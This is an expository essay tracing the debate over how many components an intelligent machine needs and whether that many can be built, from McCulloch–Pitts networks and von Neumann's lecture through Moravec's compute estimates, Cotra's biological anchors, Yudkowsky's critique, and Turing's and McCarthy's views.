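# How many components an intelligent machine needs, and whether that many can be built

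## Where the question comes from

How many parts a thinking machine would need is one of the oldest questions in artificial intelligence. It took a precise form in the 1940s, after a proof that very simple switching units, given enough of them and the right connections, can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely. The proof did not show how many units intelligence would require. If a few thousand are enough, the main obstacle is that nobody has found the design. If it takes many billions, manufacturing matters as much as design. The machine might also need more units than will ever exist, which would make it possible in principle but not in practice. People have defended each of these views, arguing over evidence from mathematics, neuroscience and engineering.

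The question goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which treated the brain as a network that carries out logic. Piccinini (2004) describes how they came to this view in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*. Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist who had wanted a logic of the nervous system since the 1920s. Walter Pitts, who was much younger, had left home at about 15 and studied logic in Chicago without enrolling for a degree. By McCulloch's account, Pitts did the hard mathematics.

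### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

Their neuron is a drastic simplification of the real one. Time advances in equal steps, and at each step the neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent. A pulse sent at one step takes effect at the next. Excitatory connections push the receiving neuron towards firing, and inhibitory connections block it. Each neuron has a threshold, a whole number, and fires at step t if it receives at least that many excitatory pulses from step t − 1 and no inhibitory ones. The wiring and the thresholds never change.

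McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model simplified real nervous systems. Learning alters the synapses (the connections between neurons), and inhibition may only raise a neuron's threshold rather than prevent it from firing. They argued that for every network with changeable synapses, there is a network with fixed wiring that behaves the same way. The fixed network needs extra neurons, arranged in loops, to store what the changeable synapses would have stored.

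Four tiny networks serve as building blocks. A neuron with threshold 1 and one excitatory input acts as a delay, repeating that input one step later. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "or" if its threshold is 1 and "and" if its threshold is 2. A neuron with threshold 1, one excitatory input and one inhibitory input computes "this and not that".

McCulloch and Pitts used these pieces to model an illusion felt on the skin. A cold object that touches the skin briefly can feel warm, while longer contact feels cold. They wanted a network with a heat receptor, a cold receptor, and two output neurons whose firing stands for the sensations of heat and cold. In their simplified timing, the cold sensation should occur at step t if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. The heat sensation should occur at t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t −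 3 but not at t − 2.

Two intermediate neurons are enough to do this. The first is a delay fed by the cold receptor. The second, which detects that the cold has stopped, takes excitation from the delay and inhibition from the cold receptor. The cold-sensation neuron has threshold 2 and listens to the delay and the cold receptor. The heat-sensation neuron has threshold 1 and listens to the heat receptor and the stop detector. That makes six neurons in all, and one can follow the pulses by hand:

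| Step | Firing when cold lasts one step | Firing when cold lasts three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 2 | delay | cold receptor, delay |
| 3 | stop detector | cold receptor, delay, cold sensation |
| 4 | heat sensation | delay, cold sensation |
| 5 | none | stop detector |
| 6 | none | heat sensation |

The brief touch produces warmth and no cold, as it should. The longer one produces cold with no warmth beforehand, but it also produces a flash of warmth at step 6, after the object has gone. McCulloch and Pitts had described long contact as giving a sensation "only of cold". The network follows their formula exactly, but the formula doesn't quite match their description, which shows that even a behaviour that takes six neurons is easy to describe slightly wrongly.

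The method works for much larger cases. The designer writes the behaviour as a formula made of the four operations, then works outwards from the innermost brackets, adding the matching building block for each operation. McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network without loops has such a formula, and that every such formula has a network without loops. Each formula has indefinitely many such networks, and they did not look for the smallest. The one restriction is that a neuron of this kind cannot fire when all its inputs are silent.

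Networks with loops were harder for them to analyse, because a pulse can circulate in a loop forever and so preserve information about the distant past. Piccinini finds this part of their paper sketchy and in places mistaken. They also asserted, without proof, that their networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can (Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes on an unlimited tape), but only if the networks have a tape attached. Piccinini points out that a popular account wrongly credits them with proving this for the networks themselves. The logician Stephen Kleene later showed that the networks without a tape are equal in power to finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states.

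### Von Neumann's two problems

John von Neumann stated the result much more broadly in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. He said that some finite network of these neurons can do anything that can be "completely and unambiguously" put into words. He thought this refuted the familiar argument that certain functions of the human nervous system are too complicated for any mechanism, because a critic who specifies such a function exactly enough to make the argument has given a description that some network can carry out.

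Taken literally, the statement is a little too strong. A balanced string of brackets is easy to define in words, but no finite automaton can check strings of every length for balance, and by Kleene's result no bare McCulloch–Pitts network can either. This exception weakens the argument about machines only a little, because a machine with a limited lifetime can receive only a finite number of different input sequences, and the theorem holds as von Neumann put it for any finite list of cases.

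He had an existence result, a proof that some network can do a task, without a useful statement of its size. Logicians were used to such results. Von Neumann remarked that they had only ever asked whether a finite number of steps leads to a result, and that they counted a number as finite even if the steps would outlast the stellar universe. An engineer has to ask how many steps are needed, partly because people build machines to get answers within a set time, and partly because every part has a small chance of failing at every step.

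Von Neumann named two problems that the theorem did not solve. One was whether the network "can be realized within a practical size", and in particular whether it fits within the physical limits of the organism. The other was whether anyone can put every existing mode of behaviour completely and unambiguously into words.

Von Neumann spent most of his time on the second. Describing how an organism might recognise a triangle is easy at first, but the description grows longer and vaguer as it expands to include triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles that are only a patch of shading. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another. He saw no basis for saying whether a full account of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number. He thought it quite possible that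 the shortest description of the visual brain's behaviour is the brain's own wiring diagram.

In the discussion after the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase about putting things into words. Von Neumann guessed that people could write down the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in perhaps 10 or 20 years. One could then use the method of McCulloch and Pitts to draw an equivalent network from that description. He suspected the network would be far larger than the brain, possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". In that case, he said, they would have lost sight of the real problem, which was to find a network that does what the brain does, fits inside a skull, runs on the body's power supply, and can grow under the control of the genes.

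Von Neumann doubted one way of designing a network, which is to catalogue outward behaviour and then turn the catalogue into wiring. He was not claiming that human abilities require an impossible number of parts, as the brain has those abilities and fits in a skull.

### Ten thousand tubes and ten billion neurons

In the lecture, von Neumann also compared existing computers with the brain. The fastest computers used vacuum tubes as switching units, glass valves in which a small voltage controls a current. The two largest machines in operation, the US Army's ENIAC at Aberdeen, Maryland, and IBM's SSEC in New York, each had about 20,000 switching units, though some of the SSEC's were electromechanical relays. Von Neumann expected the next machines to be smaller, with 2,000 to 6,000 units, so he took 10^4 as the order of magnitude for a computer. He used 10^10 for the number of neurons in the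 central nervous system, and thought the exponent was probably right to within one. By these estimates, the brain had about a million times as many switching units as a computer.

He estimated that a tube took up about a billion times the volume of a neuron and used about a billion times the energy. But tubes were faster. A tube in a computer could act about a million times a second, while a neuron needed at least 1/200 of a second to fire and recover. This made the tube 5,000 times as fast, which he reduced to about 2,000 because tubes at that rate almost never run without pauses. Sets of tubes were thus a billion times worse in size and energy but a bit over a thousand times better in speed, so he estimated that the tube was worse overall by a factor of about a million.

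A vacuum tube controls current across a gap of about a millimetre, and a neuron does the same job with a membrane about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. That ratio of 1,000 in length gives the factor of a billion in volume. This is why ENIAC weighed 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts to hold twenty ten-digit numbers, or about 700 binary digits.

Von Neumann gave three reasons why machines could not simply be made larger. The first two were that vacuum tubes were bulky and unreliable. A typical problem might take 10^12 operations, so the chance of an error in each had to be well below one in 10^12. Engineers at the time called a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations. The third reason was that nobody had a theory of how to organise a system with more than a modest number of parts, and he thought this alone would stop engineers from getting much further.

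The reliability problem had a remedy, but it required more components. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10^10 operations. On a problem of 10^12 operations it will make about a hundred errors, and its answer will be worthless. If three such machines run side by side, and after every operation any result that differs from the other two is corrected, the group fails only when two machines err on the same operation. The chance of that happening over the whole problem is about one in 33 million. This remedy triples the number of components, so the number a task needs depends on how reliable each component is.

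Von Neumann worked on the comparison for the rest of his life. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts that he was preparing lectures on it for Yale University during his final illness. They were published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958).

### Culbertson's uneconomical robots

Von Neumann had only suspected that a network drawn from a description of behaviour would be too large. In "Some Uneconomical Robots", a 1956 paper in *Automata Studies*, edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, James Culbertson showed how to design a robot with any chosen behaviour and counted the cells it would need.

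The simplest version has no memory and reacts only to what is in front of it. It has n receptors, each either on or off, and some effectors, the parts that make it move or speak. A layer of central cells lies between them, with one cell for each of the 2^n patterns the receptors can form.

The cell for a given pattern can be a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with an excitatory connection from every receptor that is on in that pattern, an inhibitory connection from every receptor that is off, and a threshold equal to the number that are on. With three receptors A, B and C, the cell for "A and C on, B off" has excitatory connections from A and C, an inhibitory connection from B, and a threshold of 2, so it fires only when A and C are on and B is off. McCulloch and Pitts had already noted that a single neuron can pick out any one state of a network in this way, except the state in which every neuron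 is silent. To detect that state, the designer can add a cell that fires all the time. The designer then decides what the robot should do for each pattern and connects the pattern's cell to the right effectors.

Three receptors need 2^3, or 8, central cells. Twenty need 2^20, or about a million, which would have made a very large but conceivable machine in 1956. Three hundred receptors, far fewer than a human retina has, need 2^300 cells, or about 10^90. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80.

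A robot like this could never hold a conversation, because its reply would depend only on the latest instant of sound. So Culbertson also designed a robot that records all its inputs and can react to its whole past. If it runs for T time steps, its history consists of n × T on-or-off values, so there are 2^(nT) possible histories, each with its own central cell.

The exponent now grows with the robot's age as well as its number of receptors. A robot with three receptors needs about a billion cells by its tenth step. A robot with twenty needs more than 10^90 by its fifteenth step, which it reaches in less than a tenth of a second if each step takes 1/200 of a second, the time von Neumann allowed for a neuron.

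Keeping the record is cheap, incidentally. Chains of delay neurons can hold twenty receptors' worth of input for fifteen steps with about 300 cells. The whole expense lies in giving every possible history a cell to itself. Such a device is a lookup-table machine: it stores a ready answer for every possible input history and computes nothing else. (Philosophers later turned it against behavioural tests of intelligence.)

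Culbertson did not expect anyone to build his robots. He said that many billions of cells would never be available, and he ended by asking how the brain manages with only 10^10 cells.

Culbertson's prediction conflates the number of switching units that can be made with the number his robots need. Single chips now carry more transistors than the many billions of units he mentioned. Better manufacturing has not changed the exponential growth in the number needed, though. Each added receptor doubles that number, even for a robot without memory, and making 10^11 components is negligible progress towards 10^90.

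The exponential, however, comes from his method, and a particular behaviour may need far fewer cells. Take a robot with 300 receptors that should jump whenever any of them fires. His recipe gives it about 10^90 central cells, but one neuron with threshold 1 does the same job. In the less trivial case of the skin illusion, the sensations depend on two receptors over three steps, so a table needs 2^6 = 64 central cells. McCulloch and Pitts needed only two intermediate neurons because the behaviour has a pattern (warmth follows when cold stops), which they built in. A table of cases doesn't use patterns and needs as many cells for a simple behaviour as for a completely arbitrary one, so the count of 2^(nT) cannot, by itself, settle how many cells a mind needs.

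*On the Design of Automata and the Interpretation of Cerebral Behavior* (Frankel, 1955) partly answered Culbertson's closing question a year before Culbertson asked it. Frankel agreed that known techniques allow the design of an automaton that imitates human behaviour as closely as one wishes. He also expected its control mechanism to be enormously complex, but he thought the main difficulty was von Neumann's second problem, writing the explicit description. He doubted that such an automaton would work anything like a brain. He preferred models like those the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed, in which chance plays a part and connections strengthen with use. These are logically simpler and so easier to design, and one very simple model he investigated showed signs of an ability to learn. On this view, the brain can work with only 10^10 cells because its behaviour did not have to be specified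 case by case.

### What to count

The figures so far have mixed tubes, relays, neurons and "central cells". From here on, a component means a basic working part of a thinking system. Several things could be that part, so a number of components means little unless the reader knows which one was counted.

In a brain, either a neuron or a synapse could count as a component. One neuron typically has thousands of synapses, so the choice changes the total by a factor of thousands. In a digital computer, the component could be a transistor or a logic gate. A transistor is the electrically controlled switch that replaced the vacuum tube. A logic gate is a small circuit, usually made of a few transistors, that performs one basic operation such as "and" or "or". Piccinini points out that the networks of 1943 are, in modern terms, logic gates and combinations of them.

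Present-day AI programs add another unit to count, the parameter. An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection between them. Each of these adjustable strengths is a number called a parameter, which people often compare with a synapse. A parameter is a stored value with no dedicated hardware, so the same transistors can process billions of parameters, one batch after another. Olshausen and Hillar's *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* traces both the digital computer and the neural network back to the paper by McCulloch and Pitts, which helps explain why the gate and the parameter both seem like natural successors to the 1943 neuron. But gates and parameters are different things, so their counts are not interchangeable.

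Units with the same name can also do different amounts of work. One of Culbertson's central cells with 300 inputs does the work of about 300 two-input gates. Von Neumann admitted that a real neuron responds in graded ways to weak stimulation, and that treating it as an on-off switch was a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, 10^10 neurons may be equivalent to many more than 10^10 switches. He also pointed out that the parts list of a machine that builds copies of itself can be cut to a single kind of part if that part does enough, so any figure is a common-sense compromise about how much a part may do.

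The positions people have taken since the unit was fixed differ in how many components they say an intelligent machine needs and how many they say anyone can build and run. The difference between the two numbers is the feasibility gap. Some people think the machine needs a very large number of components, but that industry can close the gap with enough time and money. Others believe a modest number would be enough, so the gap closed long ago and what is missing is the right program. A third group thinks the required number is too high for manufacturing ever to reach.

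## The view that very many components are needed and can be built

### Good's ultraparallel machine

The British statistician Irving John Good was among the first to argue that a thinking machine would have to be very large and that people would soon build one. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) started from the same figure as von Neumann, 10^10 neurons in the brain, and put half of them in the cerebral cortex. He then asked which features of the cortex a designer should copy, and listed the number of neurons first.

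Good based his argument for large numbers of components on a filing system. Offices that indexed documents on punched cards could give each index term its own position, so that a card with 100 positions handled 100 terms. Or they could give each term a random set of positions and punch the sets for all of a document's terms on one card. Such a card handles far more terms than it has positions, though it occasionally produces a false match, and it works best when about half the positions have holes. He thought a brain would reuse its neurons in the same way. Each concept would use a large assembly of neurons, each neuron would belong to many assemblies, and a good part of the brain would be active at any moment, whereas the computers of the time mostly did one thing after another.

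Good suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a "critical size". He guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), concerns a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good expected electronic pulses to be about a million times as fast as neurons, but the cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel. If one pulse is equivalent to one neuron firing, a machine that takes one step at a time would be 5,000 times too slow to match the cortex. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and suggested connecting its parts with tiny radio transmitters instead of wires.

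Good's estimates run from millions of artificial neurons to ten billion. He put the cost of simulating every neuron in a brain at $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron, which implies 10^10 of them. He doubted that anyone would pay that before seeing a working machine, and thought £100 million was about the most a builder could hope for. At the exchange rate of the time, that would buy some 28 million artificial neurons. He also guessed that only a machine with "millions of units capable of parallel operation" could compete with the brain at recalling what it knows, but admitted that even the need for parallelism was uncertain. Because neurons are unreliable, much of the brain's activity may provide redundancy that a machine with reliable parts would not need.

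Good made two claims about size. The first, which includes his idea of a "critical size", is that large size is necessary, so no machine with far fewer components will be intelligent. The second is that large size is nearly sufficient, so anyone with enough components will get intelligence without understanding much about how it works. For the second claim, he argued that a random network, if large enough, "will contain every network that will ever be required", and that reward and punishment could then train it much as they train a child. He also thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

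A random network may contain the right circuit, but training still has to find it, and Good had no method that he knew would work. He reported in 1959 that Frank Rosenblatt, who was designing trainable networks called perceptrons, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about them.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced guesses about size with a calculation. He did not count parts, because a processor uses the same transistors over and over. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured work per second instead, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, and he chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement before anything reaches the brain. The calculation then goes as follows:

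1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10^7 detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's job therefore takes about 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.
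4. The brain also has about 10^14 synapses. If each stores one byte, the machine needs 10^14 bytes of memory.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec also put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 10^12 instructions a second, which, by his own account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded. In the 1980s he had scaled by neurons, with somewhat different numbers, and arrived at 10^13, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Moravec believed that computing power was doubling every year, and at that rate an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years.

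Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brainpower for chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

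The history of AI gave him better evidence. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Moravec rated that as barely the power of an insect. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program rose to about 500 MIPS in eight years, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Robot vision showed the same dependence on power: 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Chess programs had run on the biggest machines all along, and chess was where AI had done best. (Chess also has exact rules, which may explain some of its success.)

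This history supports the claim that computing power is necessary. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He predicted that supercomputers would have more than enough power within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore focused on when the same power would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s.

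### When the hardware arrived

His hardware forecasts were good and, if anything, too cautious. The usual measure for large machines is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers performed per second. It differs from instructions per second by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005. By about 2020, graphics cards for home computers could do 10^14 low-precision operations per second.

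No machine in 2005 came near human intelligence, and AI researchers probably could not have made Blue Gene/L intelligent if they had been given it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, illustrates the methods of the time with the Netflix contest. In 2006 the film-rental company offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings. The winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models of about half a dozen kinds. The team did not train one much larger model, as researchers might today, because wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not work. Researchers had no standard way to get better results by using far more computation.

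Hardware that reaches Moravec's threshold is therefore not enough on its own to rival human intelligence. Moravec partly allowed for this in *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected machines running 10^14 instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected the hardware to be available.

The methods came later, and much of what he hoped for followed. By 2026, AI systems could often complete very large software projects if the results were easy to check, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year's progress in January 2026, but soon wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those on software engineering were much too conservative.

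### Sutton's lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the methods which work best in the end, "by a large margin", are general ones that can exploit more computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve, so they try to build in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but then computation gets far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it works better.

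Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

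His explanation bears on von Neumann's second problem, whether anyone can fully describe what a mind does. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop trying to write them down and instead build a system that can discover them for itself. If he is right, the short description that von Neumann looked for does not exist, but engineers don't need it. The system must store everything it discovers, which is a reason to expect a large machine, although Sutton never says how large.

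Sutton's cases show which of the competing methods won as computers improved, but they don't establish the minimum computation needed. Human knowledge also kept some of its value, since he notes that modern vision networks build in convolution, which applies the same detector at every point of an image. The Netflix entry of 2007 used learning on what was then a large amount of data, but more computation would have improved it little, so his lesson applies only once someone has found a method that keeps improving with scale.

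### Cotra's biological anchors

By 2020 such a method existed, and Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used it to update Moravec's approach. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it once, so Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (Epoch AI, 2022) sets out the structure of her draft report.

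Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She found six ways to estimate how much computation went into "training" it, and gave each a weight. The table gives her median for each in FLOP, which here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What the training should resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
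| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, 1 to 10^3 seconds of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same brain-sized network, 10^3 to 10^6 seconds per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same brain-sized network, 10^6 to 10^9 seconds per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
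| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low.

The three neural network anchors receive most of the weight. They start from the brain's processing speed, which Joseph Carlsmith had estimated at Open Philanthropy. They then use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its parameters, data and computation, to estimate how much training a network of that speed would need. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but may take months for one that runs a company.

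In the version that Yudkowsky discusses, the network has 3 × 10^14 parameters, performs 10^16 operations per second of experience, and needs 10^13 training updates. If the horizon, the amount of experience each update takes, is one second, the total is 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. A horizon of 10^3 to 10^6 seconds raises the total to between 10^32 and 10^35 FLOP, a range that includes the median for the medium horizon. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

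Unlike the other anchors, the genome anchor implies a network with fewer than a billion parameters, because a human genome holds less than a billion bytes. This network would be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the brain-sized one, but training it would still take an enormous amount of computation. So even in a framework based on the brain, a machine that takes a great deal of computation to train need not have a great many components.

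GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. To estimate when the remaining gap would be crossed, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would grow to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these assumptions she calculated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She later wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that these figures were close to her overall view at the time.

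Scott Alexander compared the forecast with events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had been about right on spending and on the price of computation, which Alexander considers impressive because it amounted to predicting the boom in giant data centres. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas the research group Epoch AI measured about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how much computation was needed to match an image classifier from 2012, and had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

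The correction makes the forecast more optimistic, but it also weakens the claim that some fixed, very large amount of computation is necessary. Over six years, the computation needed for a given result falls about fivefold at 30% a year and about 700-fold at 200% a year. Nobody has shown where the decline in required computation must stop.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a critique written as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, Yudkowsky argues that forecasts of this kind fail because they start from the wrong quantity. How much computation a machine needs, he says, depends on how much its builders know. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster has to know how fast hardware is improving, how fast knowledge is growing, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. The brain provides a single figure for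 the hardware needed, and that figure is for a design produced by evolution, which no engineer will follow.

He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that intelligent machines will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless, and he expects the same to be true of computation.

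Yudkowsky also argues that a skilled designer could manage with less computation than the brain uses. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives or recognises in a moment must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can do 1,000 parallel operations one after another, but 1,000 slow processors cannot in general speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Some tasks should therefore take far fewer operations on a fast machine. Good had also compared fast electronics with slow neurons, but he concluded that the machine would need the brain's parallelism, which Yudkowsky sees largely as a way of coping with slow parts.

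His further point, that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy, is weaker because it concerns the energy used per operation. A brain could waste energy on every operation while performing few unnecessary ones.

The analogy with watts also goes too far. Moravec's robots gradually became more capable over several decades as their computers became more powerful, and there is no comparable record for wattage. Computation is closer than energy to what a mind does, so an estimate of the brain's computation is somewhat informative, even if it cannot predict when an intelligent machine will be built.

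Defenders of Cotra's method have a stronger reply, which is that the estimate works as a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky writes this reply for Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI also gives it. Training one giant network is an unusually brute-force way to get intelligence. If it would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford it, and sooner if someone finds a cheaper way. Defenders who give this reply claim only that large size is nearly sufficient, and they give up the claim that it is necessary. Any argument from the brain probably has to give up that claim, because a working brain can show that its components are enough but not that fewer would fail.

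Yudkowsky answers that even the upper bound is not justified, since the giant network might not work. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level of its successor, GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment. Developers have gone well past GPT-4, but they also changed their methods, most visibly from 2024, when they began to let models compute for longer before answering. Alexander does not count this change as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind, and judges that progress up to early 2026 was mostly as smooth and measurable as Cotra had bet. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that Cotra's dates were too late, because either the existing approach would produce results early, as it has so far, or researchers would find a better one.

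Some forecasters have since moved towards Yudkowsky's position on the use of brain figures. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Model estimates the computation needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete, measured by the time they take a human.

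## The view that few components would do

Some people think intelligence is a compact method that nobody has found yet. They believe hardware has long been powerful enough to run it, and that a program needs enormous amounts of computation only because its designers understand so little.

### Turing's billion binary digits

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

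Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of bits it can hold. The computer he used at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. A capacity of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes, and Moravec's later figure for the brain, 10^14 bytes, is 800,000 times as large.

Turing said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, at least if it only had to match a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15, and he leaned towards the lower end. He thought that most of this capacity held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views,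 and he gave no evidence for the split between vision and thought, so his figure is an informed guess.

He also thought computers probably didn't need to be faster. Some of their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, which he called a "margin of safety". That margin is far too small if billions of neurons do useful work at the same time, as Good later assumed.

The remaining problem was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce 10^9 digits in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

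The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned well. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

Rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly, since each conveys at most one binary digit of information. Filling 10^9 binary digits would take about a billion of them. Turing therefore also wanted the machine to understand instructions in some language. He had already taught one child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

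With a child machine, the 10^9 digits include everything the machine has learned, so the part that people must design could be much smaller. Turing did not say how much smaller. He thought it might be worth trying both a very simple child machine and one with a complete system of logic built in.

By 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held many times 10^9 binary digits, but nobody had a program that could play the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. This is equally consistent with his view that the problem was "mainly one of programming" and with the view that 10^9 digits are too few.

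### McCarthy and the missing ideas

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and co-edited the volume in which Culbertson described his robots, held a similar view half a century later. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that machines built three decades earlier were already fast enough for intelligence, but that people didn't know how to program them. On that view, hardware was fast enough by about 1977.

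McCarthy's general principle was that whenever a computer does worse than people at a task, or needs a lot of computation to do as well, its programmers have failed to understand the mechanisms that do the task efficiently. A human chess player divides a position into parts, analyses them separately and then considers how they interact. Chess programs took the position as a whole, and McCarthy thought they made up for this with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions in the case of Deep Blue.

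In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy used the history of logic to explain how a simple mechanism could go undiscovered for so long. Leibniz invented binary numbers, but it was another 150 years before George Boole worked out the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and Boole missed the logic of "all" and "some". McCarthy said that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it sooner.

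The history of logic shows that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that a few of them are enough for intelligence. McCarthy's principle is also hard to test, because however much computation a successful program uses, a believer can attribute the excess to ignorance. The best evidence for the principle is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with much less computation, as Epoch AI's measurements show.

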